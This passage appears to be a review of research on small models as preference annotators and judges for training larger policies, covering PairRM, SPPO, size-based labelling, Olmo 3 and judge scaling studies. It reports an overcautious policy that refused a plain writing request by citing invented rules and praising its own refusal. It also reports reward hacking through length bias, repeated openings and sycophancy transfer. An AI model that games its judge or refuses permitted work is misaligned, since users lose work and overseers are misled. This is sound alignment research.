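Neither group asked people to compare the finished policies, so almost all the results above depend on reward models, some of which are better gold standards than others. Tao and Li's main evaluator for dialogue had about 7 billion parameters. For summaries, both groups relied on an older model with fewer than 500 million, hardly larger than the annotators, which makes it more likely that the evaluator and annotators make the same errors.

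Both groups used GPT-4 as a second opinion. Tao and Li had it compare the two kinds of policy on 100 prompts for each of five policies, and found win rates close to 50%. With 100 prompts the margin of error is about 10 points either way, so this check would have missed a moderate difference, but it makes a large hidden loss of quality unlikely.

Afzali and colleagues' GPT-4 results are more favourable to the small annotators. They had GPT-4 compare responses from the largest OPT and Qwen policies with a baseline, for each of the three losses. On HH-RLHF and the Reddit summaries, policies trained with confidence weighting had a higher win rate than those trained on human labels in 11 of 12 cases, by 4.3 points on average. The prompt always showed the policy's response first, which may have shifted the win rates, although it probably affected both kinds of policy about equally. The study also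 uses UltraFeedback, but the "human" labels there are GPT-4's scores, so that dataset cannot show how a small annotator compares with people.

The agreement between two different kinds of evaluator makes it more plausible that confidence weighting has a real benefit. But each comparison comes from a single training run, and any benefit may come from the weighting rather than from the small model's judgement.

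### Size and tuning

Tao and Li also varied the annotator while keeping the policy at 1.3 billion parameters. The policy scored 4.84 when trained on labels from OPT-125M, 4.78 with OPT-1.3B, 4.91 with Llama 3 8B and 4.63 with human labels. It scored lowest, at 4.52, with labels from GPT-4. Tao and Li conclude that the annotator's size has little effect on how useful its labels are.

The comparison with GPT-4 cannot support this, because GPT-4 differed from the other three annotators in both size and training. Those three had trained on about 50,000 of the crowd workers' choices, while GPT-4 had only a prompt modelled on Lee and colleagues'. It had no way of knowing, for example, how these particular crowd workers weighed helpfulness against caution, and it was scored by reward models that had learned from preference data. Tao and Li recognise the difference and attribute the small model's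 success to its training on the task. Separating the effects of size and training would take a version of GPT-4 trained on the same labels, or an OPT-125M with only a prompt. The prompted OPT-125M would almost certainly fail, since models of that size cannot reliably follow such instructions.

The three trained annotators allow a fairer comparison. Their scores span 0.13 points, much less than the standard deviation of 0.35 between data splits. Annotator size therefore made no visible difference, but a modest one could have gone unnoticed. The policy also had only 1.3 billion parameters, so it may not have been able to make much use of better labels.

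Afzali and colleagues trained four Qwen2.5 annotators in the same way and evaluated their labels directly. The table shows how well those labels agree with human labels.

| Annotator's parameters | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 63.5% | 63.2% | 60.7% |
| 1.5 billion | 65.9% | 64.7% | 61.0% |
| 3 billion | 66.6% | 65.3% | 61.6% |
| 7 billion | 67.1% | 67.2% | 62.9% |

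A model 14 times as large gained 2 to 4 points. The gain appears at every step on all three datasets, so size helps a little even after tuning. By contrast, PaLM 2 L led PaLM 2 XS by 15 points when both relied on a prompt. Training on human labels appears to remove most of a larger model's advantage, at least for pairs like these. Afzali and colleagues did not train policies on the larger annotators' labels.

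A drawback of tuning is that the annotator depends on whoever supplied the labels. When Afzali and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on a mixture of 80% harmlessness pairs and 20% helpfulness pairs, the 7-billion-parameter policy scored 3.1 points lower on helpfulness than with an even mixture. With the proportions reversed, it scored 4.4 points lower on harmlessness. They also trained annotators for helpfulness on data in which some labels deliberately favoured harmful replies. Raising the share of these labels from 5% to 20% lowered the policy's harmlessness score from 69.3% to 65.1% with confidence weighting, and from 70.1% to 62.2% with Tao and Li's method.

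### Responses from newer policies

The replies in HH-RLHF came from assistants that Anthropic was developing in 2022, and many have faults that a very small model can detect. Two replies from a current policy are likely to be closer in quality, and OPT-125M's labels were least reliable on close pairs. Both groups tried newer policies, such as Mistral and Qwen2.5, but still trained them on the old pairs. Afzali and colleagues also tested human-written answers from Reddit forums on subjects such as baking and philosophy, with users' votes as the human labels. Confidence weighting averaged 56.6% there, against 55.8% for Tao and Li's method and 53.9% for the votes, so all three barely improved on the starting policy.

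In the most direct test, the annotator judged new responses during training. A Qwen2.5 policy with 3 billion parameters wrote two responses to each prompt, and Qwen2.5-0.5B, trained on the human-labelled pairs as before, chose between them. With confidence weighting, the policy reached 55.1% on HH-RLHF and 46.2% on summaries, which is worse than before training. Afzali and colleagues compare these figures with 61.3% and 56.6% for the same method with a fixed set of pairs. Those two numbers are identical to the results reported elsewhere for a 13-billion-parameter OPT policy and may be a copying error. The main results give the 3-billion Qwen policy 73.3% and 62.7%, which would make the decline much larger.

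Afzali and colleagues attribute the failure to a mismatch between the policy's new responses and the pairs the annotator was trained on, and they suggest that a small annotator used this way would need continual retraining as the policy changes. The annotator's size does not seem to have been the problem. When they used a publicly available reward model in the same experiment, also with 0.5 billion parameters but trained on different data, the policy reached 85.3% on HH-RLHF and 66.9% on summaries.

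## Small rankers in open-model training, and pairs that need no ranker

Developers of open models had been using small, ready-made annotators for about two years before Afzali and colleagues tried one. One of these, PairRM, has about 0.4 billion parameters and labelled responses for policies with 7 and 8 billion parameters. A later method uses no annotator and labels each response according to which model wrote it.

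### How PairRM compares two responses

PairRM came out of a project that sent each prompt to eleven open models and combined their best answers. In *LLM-Blender*, Jiang, Ren and Lin (2023) argued that answers from capable models often differ too subtly for a ranker to score them one at a time. PairRM takes the prompt and two responses as a single text and scores each response. The gap between the scores indicates its confidence that one is better. To reduce position bias, Jiang and colleagues shuffled the order of the responses during training and compared each pair in both orders when ranking.

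The original ranker trained on 100,000 prompts with reference answers, not on human preferences, and learned to favour whichever response was more similar to the reference. ChatGPT or GPT-4 had written about 93% of the references in the full dataset, so the ranker largely learned to recognise text like theirs. The released PairRM was trained on different data, which *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes as high-quality human preference datasets.

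### One round of self-play

Wu and colleagues used PairRM to further train the assistant versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. They split about 60,000 prompts evenly across three rounds of their method, SPPO. In each round, the current policy writes five responses to each prompt. PairRM compares the five with one another, and the logistic function turns each difference in score into the probability that one response beats the other.

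Averaging these probabilities gives each response an estimated win rate. If a response beats the other four with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7, and a comparison with itself counts as 0.5, its win rate is 0.74. The training set keeps only the responses with the highest and lowest average PairRM scores. For each of them, the loss is

$$L = \left( \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)} - \eta\left(\hat{P} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right) \right)^2$$

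where $\pi_t$ is the policy at the start of the round, $\hat{P}$ is the estimated win rate and $\eta$ is a constant. A win rate of 0.74 pushes the response's probability up, 0.5 leaves it alone and 0.2 pushes it down. DPO only widens the gap between two responses, and can do this while making both less probable. SPPO gives each response a target of its own. The updated policy then writes the responses for the next round, while PairRM stays unchanged.

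Five responses make ten pairs, so three rounds require about 600,000 comparisons. At the prices assumed earlier, these would cost about $24,000 with a frontier model and about $8 in computing with a model of PairRM's size.

### Benchmark gains and longer responses

Wu and colleagues' main benchmark was AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a policy's responses to 805 prompts with its own responses. The benchmark also reports a length-controlled win rate, which corrects for the judge's length bias. All the trained policies in the table went through three rounds of training with PairRM as the annotator.

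| Policy | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, before training | 17.1% | 14.7% | 1,676 |
| Mistral 7B, SPPO | 28.5% | 31.0% | 2,163 |
| Mistral 7B, DPO | 22.3% | 23.4% | 2,189 |
| Mistral 7B, IPO | 20.1% | 22.5% | 2,760 |
| Mistral 7B, Snorkel's DPO recipe | 26.4% | 30.2% | 2,736 |
| Llama 3 8B, before training | 22.9% | 22.6% | 1,899 |
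| Llama 3 8B, SPPO | 38.8% | 39.9% | 2,066 |

SPPO raised Mistral's raw win rate by 16 points, but it also made the model's responses 29% longer, and the gain was 11 points after controlling for length. Llama's length-controlled gain was 16 points, and its responses became only 9% longer, so length explains little of its improvement. SPPO's advantage over other training methods is less certain. Snorkel's released model, which was trained using DPO with the same annotator and prompts, did better than Wu and colleagues' own DPO runs and came within about 2 points of SPPO.

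IPO shows what can go wrong with a fixed annotator. PairRM ranked each new version of the IPO policy above the last, but the length-controlled win rate fell from 23.8% after the first round to 20.1% after the third. Responses grew by more than 1,000 characters over the same rounds. Wu and colleagues believe that the policy was exploiting PairRM's bias toward longer text. A larger annotator would not necessarily have prevented this. In an earlier project they cite, a 70-billion-parameter model judged its own responses, and their average length rose from 1,092 to 2,552 characters between the first and third rounds.

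PairRM's preferences also did not reliably improve other skills. Three rounds of DPO lowered Mistral's score on school mathematics problems from 41.9% to 32.3%. SPPO avoided this loss but raised Mistral's average over six standard tests by less than a point.

These recipes and the models they trained are now outdated. Even in 2024, the models' win rates were a poor guide to general ability. Llama 3 8B trained with SPPO, for example, came within 2 points of Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's strongest model, on the length-controlled measure.

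### Labelling by model size

In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) replaced the annotator with a rule. Two models from the same family answered each prompt, and the larger model's response always counted as preferred. They used these pairs to train Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open 8-billion-parameter model that had learned from example answers but not yet from preferences.

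The standard preference data for this policy, the Tülu 3 dataset, contains responses from much stronger models. GPT-4o's preference labels alone cost about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts but replaced the responses and labels.

| Preference data | Preferred model's own score | Policy's score after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
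| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Same Qwen 3B and 1.5B responses, GPT-4o labels | – | 62.9 |
| Tülu 3 dataset, GPT-4o labels | – | 63.0 |

The scores are averages over 11 benchmarks. With the best pair of small models, the size rule did as well as a strong annotator choosing between strong models' responses. GPT-4o disagreed with the rule on about one pair in five, but training on its labels for the same responses brought no improvement. The benchmarks test skills such as mathematics, coding and following instructions, so the results do not show that people would like the two policies equally well.

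### Why weaker responses can teach a stronger policy

A model trained to imitate a weaker model's responses learns their faults along with their strengths. DPO can avoid teaching some of these faults, because it trains on the differences between the two responses in a preference pair, and a mistake that both contain has little effect.

Geng and colleagues showed this using a deliberately trivial measure of quality, the number of bold section headings. Llama 3.2 3B originally wrote an average of 5.9 per response. Training it to imitate responses with three headings lowered the average to 4.4, but DPO on pairs where three headings were preferred to two raised it to 81. The модель had learned to add more headings, far beyond the number in either example. Reversing the labels lowered the average to 1.1. The experiment also shows the risk of over-optimisation, because readers don't want 81 headings.

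They also proved a version of the idea for logistic regression, a simple classifier whose knowledge amounts to a direction in a space with many dimensions. Its accuracy depends on the angle between that direction and the correct one, $\theta^*$. Training a student to prefer a better teacher's labels over a worse teacher's moves it, on average, along the difference between the teachers' directions, $v = \theta_c - \theta_r$, with both scaled to length 1. The part of this movement that points the right way is

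$$\langle v, \theta^* \rangle = \alpha_c - \alpha_r$$

where $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ are the cosines of the teachers' angles to $\theta^*$. Teachers that are 70% and 60% accurate have cosines of 0.59 and 0.31, so the difference is 0.28. It is positive even though a student with 80% accuracy, and a cosine of 0.81, is better than both.

The rest of $v$ consists of the teachers' errors, which could make the student worse, but in many dimensions they rarely line up with the student's own errors. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of randomly chosen teacher pairs with these accuracies can improve the student. Training still has to stop before the errors build up. Language models are far more complicated than this classifier, so the proof shows how the method can work but doesn't guarantee that it will.

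In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in mathematical reasoning. For an 8-billion-parameter policy, unchecked pairs from a 7B and a 3B model worked about as well as pairs from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 with verified answers. But correctness explained only part of the benefit. In a separate test with pairs from a single 4B model, even training the policy to prefer wrong answers to right ones raised its mathematics score slightly. The researchers attribute this to the quality of the reasoning, but some of the gain may not have depended on the labels.

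### Where the size rule fails

The rule trains the policy in the wrong direction whenever the smaller model is better at the skill in question. For example, Qwen 2.5 3B is easier to trick into answering harmful requests than the 1.5B version, and training on responses from these two models lowered the policy's average score for resisting such tricks from 90.1 to 74.7. Training on the Tülu 3 data also lowered the score, to 79.1, so the prompts may be part of the cause. Size is an even less reliable guide across model families, because a newer small model can easily be better than an older large one.

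Training on correctly ranked pairs can still make a policy worse. This happened when Geng and colleagues paired responses from Qwen 2.5 72B with responses from the 32B or 14B version. They suspect that both responses were so much better than the policy's own that making the rejected one less probable discouraged good behaviour.

The rule also cannot rank two responses from the same policy, because the same model wrote both. It therefore cannot replace a live judge, or PairRM in a round of SPPO.

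Consistent differences in style pose another problem. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, point out that a policy may learn to recognise which model wrote a response instead of what makes it better. If a feature appears in a share $p_c$ of the larger model's responses and $p_r$ of the smaller model's, and the two models write independently, that feature alone predicts the label with accuracy

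$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

If the larger model uses bold text in 90% of responses and the smaller one in 30%, a policy could get 80% of the labels right from bold text alone. More data from the same two models would not remove this shortcut.

Curci and colleagues trained policies with 1 to 8 billion parameters on such pairs. These policies did much worse than those trained on responses from many models, labeled by a language model. For a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 policy, the labeled many-model data raised the average score by 4.8 points, while these pairs lowered it by 0.1 on average. In the Qwen3 pairs, the larger model's response was longer about 82% of the time. OLMo 2 pairs without this bias also did poorly, so length does not fully explain the results. Drawing responses from nine models, still without an annotator, improved the average for three of four policies but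 did not close the gap with the labeled data.

This conflicts with Geng and colleagues' results, which included a successful test on a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 policy, possibly because Curci and colleagues did not test the pair that had worked best, Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B. The preferred responses in that pair were slightly shorter on average, so the policy could not succeed just by writing more. The size rule may depend heavily on which two models a developer picks.

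An unwanted trait can also spread through prompts unrelated to it. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports this for the habit of agreeing with users whether or not they are right. Its experiments included pairs from Qwen3 32B and 0.6B, the two models that supplied much of the preference data for Olmo 3.

### The annotators behind Olmo 3

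The Allen Institute for AI publishes the data and training methods for its Olmo models. *Olmo 3* (2025), which also covers the later Olmo 3.1 models, describes policies with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Their preference data includes pairs in which Qwen3 32B wrote the preferred response and Qwen3 0.6B the rejected one. For the version that answers without long reasoning, the institute added pairs labelled by GPT-4.1, whose size OpenAI has not disclosed. The table compares the sources on a 7-billion-parameter development model.

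| Preference data | Average over nine benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 51.9 |
| Older OLMo 2 data | 55.5 |
| Newer models' responses, GPT-4.1 labels | 55.4 |
| Same, with weaker models' responses added | 56.3 |
| Same, always rejecting the lowest-scored response | 57.4 |
| Qwen3 32B over 0.6B, no annotator | 57.6 |
| Both of the last two | 60.4 |

Updating the annotator and the models that wrote the responses did not help until the developers made the rejected responses worse. They suspect that most of the newer responses were too good to provide a useful contrast. Combining the two kinds of pair gave the best average, but more than two thirds of its lead over the size rule alone came from one reasoning benchmark, BigBenchHard.

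In the reasoning version of Olmo 3, training a 7-billion-parameter policy to imitate Qwen3 32B lowered its average score from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs raised it from 70.3 to 72.9. This supports training on preference pairs instead of imitation. However, Qwen3 32B scored 83.2, so the policy was learning from a stronger model, and the experiment does not test whether a policy can learn from two weaker ones.

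The Qwen3 pairs also favoured long answers. In a fifth of them, the preferred response was at least 564 tokens longer. For the version without long reasoning, the developers limited the difference to 100 tokens in chat data. The limit lowered some benchmark scores at first, but the model did better after reinforcement learning.

That stage again uses a live judge, Qwen3 32B, which scores chat responses between 0 and 1, while programs check mathematics, code and precise instruction-following. The judge is more than four times the size of the smaller policy and about as large as the larger one. The terms of some large commercial models restrict the use of their outputs to build competing models, which is a reason to use open annotators such as Qwen3. But open annotators can be large, and Olmo 3 does not use a small model to label preferences at any stage.

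## Judge size against policy size in creative writing

Few of the experiments so far varied judge size and policy size together. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) did so within one model family, Qwen3, with judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and policies of 0.6 to 8 billion. The task was writing short stories, where no program can check the answer and readers often disagree.

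### From Reddit votes to a trained policy

The preferences came from a Reddit forum where users write stories from prompts and vote on each other's work. In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) turned these votes into preference pairs. A story may have more votes only because it has been online longer, so they kept a pair only if the more popular story was also newer. They also required at least 10 votes per story and a clear margin between the two. The preferred story was still longer in 65% of pairs, so they removed pairs until length did not predict the winner. The filters mattered more than the amount of data. A small reward model trained on 395,000 pairs without the check on posting time levelled off at 65% accuracy, while the best models trained on the 43,827 filtered pairs reached 78%.

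Raychev and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 21,000 of the filtered pairs. On 1,000 other pairs, it picked the story with more votes 79% of the time. They used this model as the gold evaluator to relabel about 21,800 further pairs of human-written stories, then trained the smaller judges on those labels.

Each judge then provided the preference labels for training a policy by online DPO, the method Guo and colleagues had used with PaLM 2. The judge compares each pair of responses in both orders, and the training code discards the pair if the two verdicts cancel out. A run lasted about 460 steps of 192 prompts, or roughly 88,000 prompts in total.

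The most accurate 4-billion-parameter judge agreed with the gold evaluator on 83% of pairs, and the gold evaluator agreed with the votes on 79%. If the judge's disagreements were unrelated to the gold evaluator's mistakes, the judge would match the votes on only about 69% of pairs (0.79 × 0.83 + 0.21 × 0.17). The gold evaluator also rated the finished policies, so the experiment measures how well a small judge passes on the larger model's preferences, which readers may not share.

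### Elo ratings

Every 10 steps, the policy wrote stories for a fixed set of prompts, and the gold evaluator compared them with stories from other runs and other stages of training. Raychev and colleagues summarised the results as Elo ratings, a system best known from chess. It is the Bradley-Terry model on a different scale:

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_i - R_j)/400}}$$

Here $R_i$ and $R_j$ are the ratings of two versions of a policy. A lead of 100 points gives a 64% chance of winning a comparison, and a lead of 400 gives 91%. As with Bradley-Terry scores, only differences between ratings are meaningful, and only for policies that were rated together. Some of the experiments below have separate ratings, so a policy rated 961 in one may be better than a policy rated 1,400 in another.

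### Gains from larger judges and larger policies

The researchers trained two kinds of judge. An answer-only judge picks the better story immediately, and a reasoning judge writes out its reasoning before picking. The table gives the average of each run's five highest ratings from the gold evaluator.

| Policy | Judge | Answer-only judge | Reasoning judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 4 billion | 1,467 | about 1,326 |
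| 4 billion | 8 billion | 1,513 | 1,488 |
| 4 billion | 14 billion | 1,630 | 1,437 |
| 8 billion | 4 billion | 1,645 | 1,402 |

With answer-only judges, a 4-billion-parameter policy kept improving as the judge grew well beyond 4 billion parameters. Under the gold evaluator, the policy trained with the 14-billion judge would beat the one trained with the 4-billion judge about 72% of the time. However, the highest-rated run overall trained an 8-billion policy with a 4-billion judge.

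In that run, a judge half the policy's size did not cancel the larger policy's advantage. This does not mean that the small judge was especially good at training the policy, because an 8-billion-parameter model probably writes better stories than a 4-billion-parameter one before this training begins, and the ratings measure the finished policy, not how much it improved.

The near-tie at the top also favors large judges, because a developer pays for the judge only during training but for the policy every time somebody uses it. The 4-billion-parameter policy trained with the 14-billion judge finished 15 points behind the 8-billion policy, equivalent to losing 52% of comparisons, and would cost about half as much to run.

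Raychev and colleagues also fitted a formula in which the rating rises by a fixed amount each time either size doubles. With answer-only judges, doubling the policy's size goes with a gain of 176 points and doubling the judge's size with a gain of 136. With reasoning judges, the gains are 119 and 116. The formula accounts for 95% of the variation in ratings, but the researchers rightly call it descriptive, because it has six coefficients fitted to only 16 runs, one for each setting. In effect, it fits three coefficients to eight runs for each kind of judge.

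The gains also varied between judge sizes. Doubling the answer-only judge from 4 to 8 billion parameters added 46 points, while the smaller increase from 8 to 14 billion added 117. Between 4 and 14 billion, the gain was about 90 points per doubling, so the fitted 136 must depend heavily on the smallest judges.

A more serious limitation is that the researchers varied the policy's size only with a 4-billion-parameter judge, and the judge's size only with a 4-billion-parameter policy. They did not, for example, train an 8-billion policy with a 14-billion or 0.6-billion judge. The experiment therefore can't show whether larger policies need larger judges, which a developer would have to know before choosing a small judge.

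Changing $\beta$, which controls how closely DPO keeps the policy to its starting point, had a larger effect than any of these changes in size. When the researchers lowered it from 0.1 to 0.002 in a separate test with an answer-only judge, the highest rating rose from 357 to 1,122. The main runs used 0.02, and the benefit of a larger judge might differ at another value.

Experiments with larger judges suggest that increasing judge size eventually brings little improvement. *RANGER* (2026) uses a language model's scores to train an agent to search for information in a graph. With an 8-billion-parameter judge instead of a 24-billion one, the agent performed worse than an existing method, but a 128-billion judge was only marginally better than the 24-billion one. *QUBRIC* (2026) reports that Qwen3 judges with 32 and 235 billion parameters and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced comparable policies. Raychev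 and colleagues' largest judge had 14 billion parameters, so their gains may all come from the range where a larger judge still helps.

### Judges that reason before answering

The answer-only judges learned to predict the gold evaluator's verdict directly. Raychev and colleagues trained the reasoning judges with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. The judge reasons through the same pair eight times, and training makes the attempts that end in the correct verdict more probable. This raised a 4-billion-parameter judge's agreement with the gold evaluator from 60.0% to 83.2%. Training the same judge to imitate the reasoning of an untuned 32-billion-parameter model raised it only to 64.7%.

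The training method may explain why Fein and colleagues found that reasoning made judges of creative writing less accurate. Their judges learned to imitate explanations written by GPT-4.1, and accuracy fell from 78% to 72%. With GRPO, reasoning judges agreed with the gold evaluator more often than answer-only judges at every size.

But the more accurate judges usually trained worse policies. The policy trained with the answer-only judge had the higher rating in seven of eight matched settings, all except the one with the smallest policy, which had 0.6 billion parameters. Its average lead over all eight was 107 points, equivalent to winning 65% of comparisons. When the researchers resampled the gold evaluator's verdicts to estimate the margin of error, the lead was clearly above zero in five of the eight settings.

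Policies trained with reasoning judges also lost more of their gains to over-optimisation. They fell by an average of 130 points between their best rating and the end of training, compared with 60 for policies trained with answer-only judges. In one run with a 4-billion-parameter policy and a reasoning judge of the same size, the policy's rating under its own judge rose from 1,808 to 1,971 over the last 140 steps, while its rating under the gold evaluator fell from 803 to 501. By then, an untuned reasoning judge of the same size had produced a better policy, rated 542. The largest policy began to decline earlier, after peaking around step 130, compared with around step 320 for the 4-billion-parameter policy.

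Raychev and colleagues saved a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge at several points in its training, used each version to train a policy, and found that even among versions of the same judge, the most accurate did not train the best policy. The version saved after 250 steps agreed with the gold evaluator 79.2% of the time and trained a better policy than the version saved after 300 steps, which agreed 82.3% of the time. They made this comparison only once, so the order of the two may be due to chance, but the extra 3 points of accuracy brought no visible benefit.

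### Accuracy and value in training

One reason for the mismatch is that the accuracy test used stories by people, while the judge in training compares stories by a policy that keeps changing. Another is that mistakes differ in their effect. In DPO, let $\Delta$ be the difference $g(y_w) - g(y_l)$, which measures how much more training has favoured the better response than the worse one. Reversing a label changes the gradient, the direction in which the update moves the parameters, by

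$$\beta\, \nabla_\theta \Delta$$

where $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters. This quantity is different for every pair. Two judges that each mislabel 20% of pairs can therefore push the policy in quite different directions, depending on which pairs they get wrong. Raychev and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation, but they did not measure it.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a reward model can rank every response correctly and still train a policy very slowly, if it gives nearly the same score to all the responses the policy is likely to write. The minimum training time for a given improvement scales as the variance of those scores to the power of −1/3, so a variance a thousand times smaller makes the minimum time ten times as long. The variance depends on the policy's responses, so a reward model that suits one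 policy may train another slowly. The proof does not apply directly to Raychev and colleagues' judges, which only pick a winner and don't give scores.

Accuracy is also a weak guide to policy quality on other tasks. *RewardBench 2* (2025) includes eight reward models that scored between 55.5 and 68.5 on its test. The policies trained with them all scored between 59.5 and 60.7, and the best policy came from the reward model with the lowest test score. *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024) reports that moderately accurate reward models trained better policies than the most accurate ones.

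*ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) reports the most relevant case for a developer considering a small annotator. A reward model with 8 billion parameters did better on the RewardBench 2 test than general models prompted as judges, including one with 235 billion. But labels based on the reward model's scores made the fine-tuned models significantly worse, and the researchers used the 235-billion-parameter model instead.

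The order in which a judge gives its critique and verdict can matter as much as its size. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained policies with 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters to answer medical and scientific questions, using judges with 3 or 20 billion parameters. When the judge wrote a critique before each verdict, the larger judge produced the better policy in seven of eight comparisons. When the verdict came first, the smaller judge produced the better policy in four, the larger judge did in three, and they tied in one.

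Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge may write a wrong critique and then follow it. That would fit the results for stories, although many of the differences are no larger than the variation between repeated runs. The 3-billion-parameter judge also did slightly better when it gave a critique after its verdict than when it gave only a verdict. A critique cannot influence a verdict that comes before it, so this advantage must come from the wording of the prompt or from chance.

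### A study in which reasoning judges did better

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite result on general instructions in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. Their gold evaluator was gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, which scored responses from 0 to 9. They trained Qwen3 judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on these scores, then used the judges to train three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

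Every policy trained with an answer-only judge ended up severely over-optimised. With larger judges, the policies' scores under the gold evaluator peaked higher and declined later, but they still declined with the 14-billion-parameter judge. With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the scores kept rising to the end of training.

The responses behind these scores were mostly useless. When a user asked for at least 350 words on habits that lead to success, an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy refused on the grounds that platform rules forbade it to write text. It then added a marker for the end of the response, a note praising the refusal, and an invented rule that banned exactly this request. Liu and colleagues read 100 of this policy's responses and found the same strategy throughout. The gold evaluator still gave these responses high scores, even though it had been told to look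 for responses designed to win them.

The policy's responses also misled other judges. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which GPT-4.1 compares responses, the policy beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. It ranked above Gemini 2.5, although the judge used to train it had only 4 billion parameters. Training with a small judge can evidently teach a policy to exploit weaknesses that much larger judges share.

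The two studies differ in several ways that could explain their results.

| | Raychev and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Gold evaluator | Qwen3-32B, trained on votes, answers directly | gpt-oss-120b, reasons before answering |
| How reasoning judges learned | Rewards for matching the gold verdict | Imitation of the gold evaluator's reasoning, then rewards for matching its scores |
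| Judge's output | The better of two stories | A score from 0 to 9 |
| Policy training | Online DPO, about 460 steps | GRPO, up to 1,200 steps |
| Higher gold ratings from | Answer-only judges | Reasoning judges |

The form of the judges' output probably doesn't explain the disagreement, because Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with an 8-billion-parameter judge that compared pairs, and the reasoning version did better again. The way the reasoning judges were trained is a more likely explanation. Liu and colleagues also trained reasoning judges with rewards alone, much as Raychev and colleagues had done, and policies trained with those judges over-optimised just as policies trained with answer-only judges did. So the studies agree on the one kind of reasoning judge they both tested.

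This difference in outcome had little to do with accuracy. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with the gold evaluator and 0 is chance, the 4-billion-parameter judge scored 85.9 with imitation and 85.1 without it. The 14-billion-parameter answer-only judge scored 87.8, yet its policies still collapsed under the gold evaluator.

In each study, the best judges reached their verdicts the same way as the gold evaluator. Answer-only judges won in Raychev and colleagues' study, where the gold evaluator answers directly, while in Liu and colleagues' study the gold evaluator reasons, and the judges that had copied its reasoning won. A judge that resembles the gold evaluator may also make the same mistakes, as clearly happened with the useless refusals, which both misjudged. Raychev and colleagues suspect, but did not test, a similar effect in their own results. They suggest that a tuned judge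 may fall back on the preferences of the model it started from when the text is unfamiliar, and their gold evaluator and answer-only judges all started from Qwen3 models.

The length of training may also have mattered. Liu and colleagues' policies improved slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then very quickly, apparently once they had found the strategy. Raychev and colleagues stopped training at about 460 steps, although a step is not the same amount of training in the two studies.

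### Whether the stories improved

No human rated the stories in Raychev and colleagues' experiment. The gold evaluator agreed with votes 79% of the time on stories that people wrote, but a related result suggests that such models are less reliable on machine-written ones. Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, then used a reward model with 78% accuracy on the Reddit pairs to pick the best and the worst. Readers preferred its best story 57% of the time and its worst 41%. If readers see so little difference between the stories a reward model ranks best and worst, a gain of 100 or 200 Elo points may be hard to notice.

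Raychev and colleagues also used a second judge, a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, to compare stories from policies trained with answer-only and reasoning judges. It preferred the answer-only side in 42 of 80 comparisons: 17 of 40 when the training judges had 4 billion parameters, and 25 of 40 when they had 14 billion. The researchers call this inconclusive, but it casts doubt on the gold ratings. Those ratings imply that the answer-only side should have won about 60 of the 80 comparisons, and chance is very unlikely to explain a shortfall of 18. The second judge therefore did not share the gold evaluator's strong preference, even though both models belong to the same family.

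The stories give one indication of what the gold evaluator rewarded. With a policy and an answer-only judge of 4 billion parameters each, 94% of the stories written when the policy's rating was highest opened with the same line. This policy's stories also repeated lines more often than those from the policy trained with the reasoning judge. Each comparison involves two stories written for the same prompt, so neither the judge nor the gold evaluator could detect that the policy was opening nearly every story the same way.

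## A smaller Gemini model as the only judge in reinforcement learning

Competition mathematics allows a firmer test than short stories because every question has a correct answer, which removes the need for a gold evaluator. In the Google DeepMind study *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used it to measure what happens when a small judge supplies the whole reward for a stronger policy. They used the correct answers only to measure the results, except in one comparison run that used them as the reward.

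### How the judge set the reward

The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small commercial model whose parameters stayed fixed during training. The policy was a model in the larger Gemini 2.5 Flash class that had been trained on example answers, but not yet with reinforcement learning. Google has not disclosed either model's size. The questions resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students. When Kenton and colleagues had the judge answer the questions itself, it got 66.7% right on the validation set, the half of the data they held back from training. The policy's accuracy started slightly below this level and soon exceeded it, so for most of the training the judge was grading a model more accurate than itself.

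For each solution, the judge receives the question and the policy's written working, then labels the final answer correct or incorrect. It does this eight times independently, and the reward is the share of "correct" labels, so six out of eight gives 0.75. Averaging reduces the effect of the judge's random errors but not of its consistent ones.

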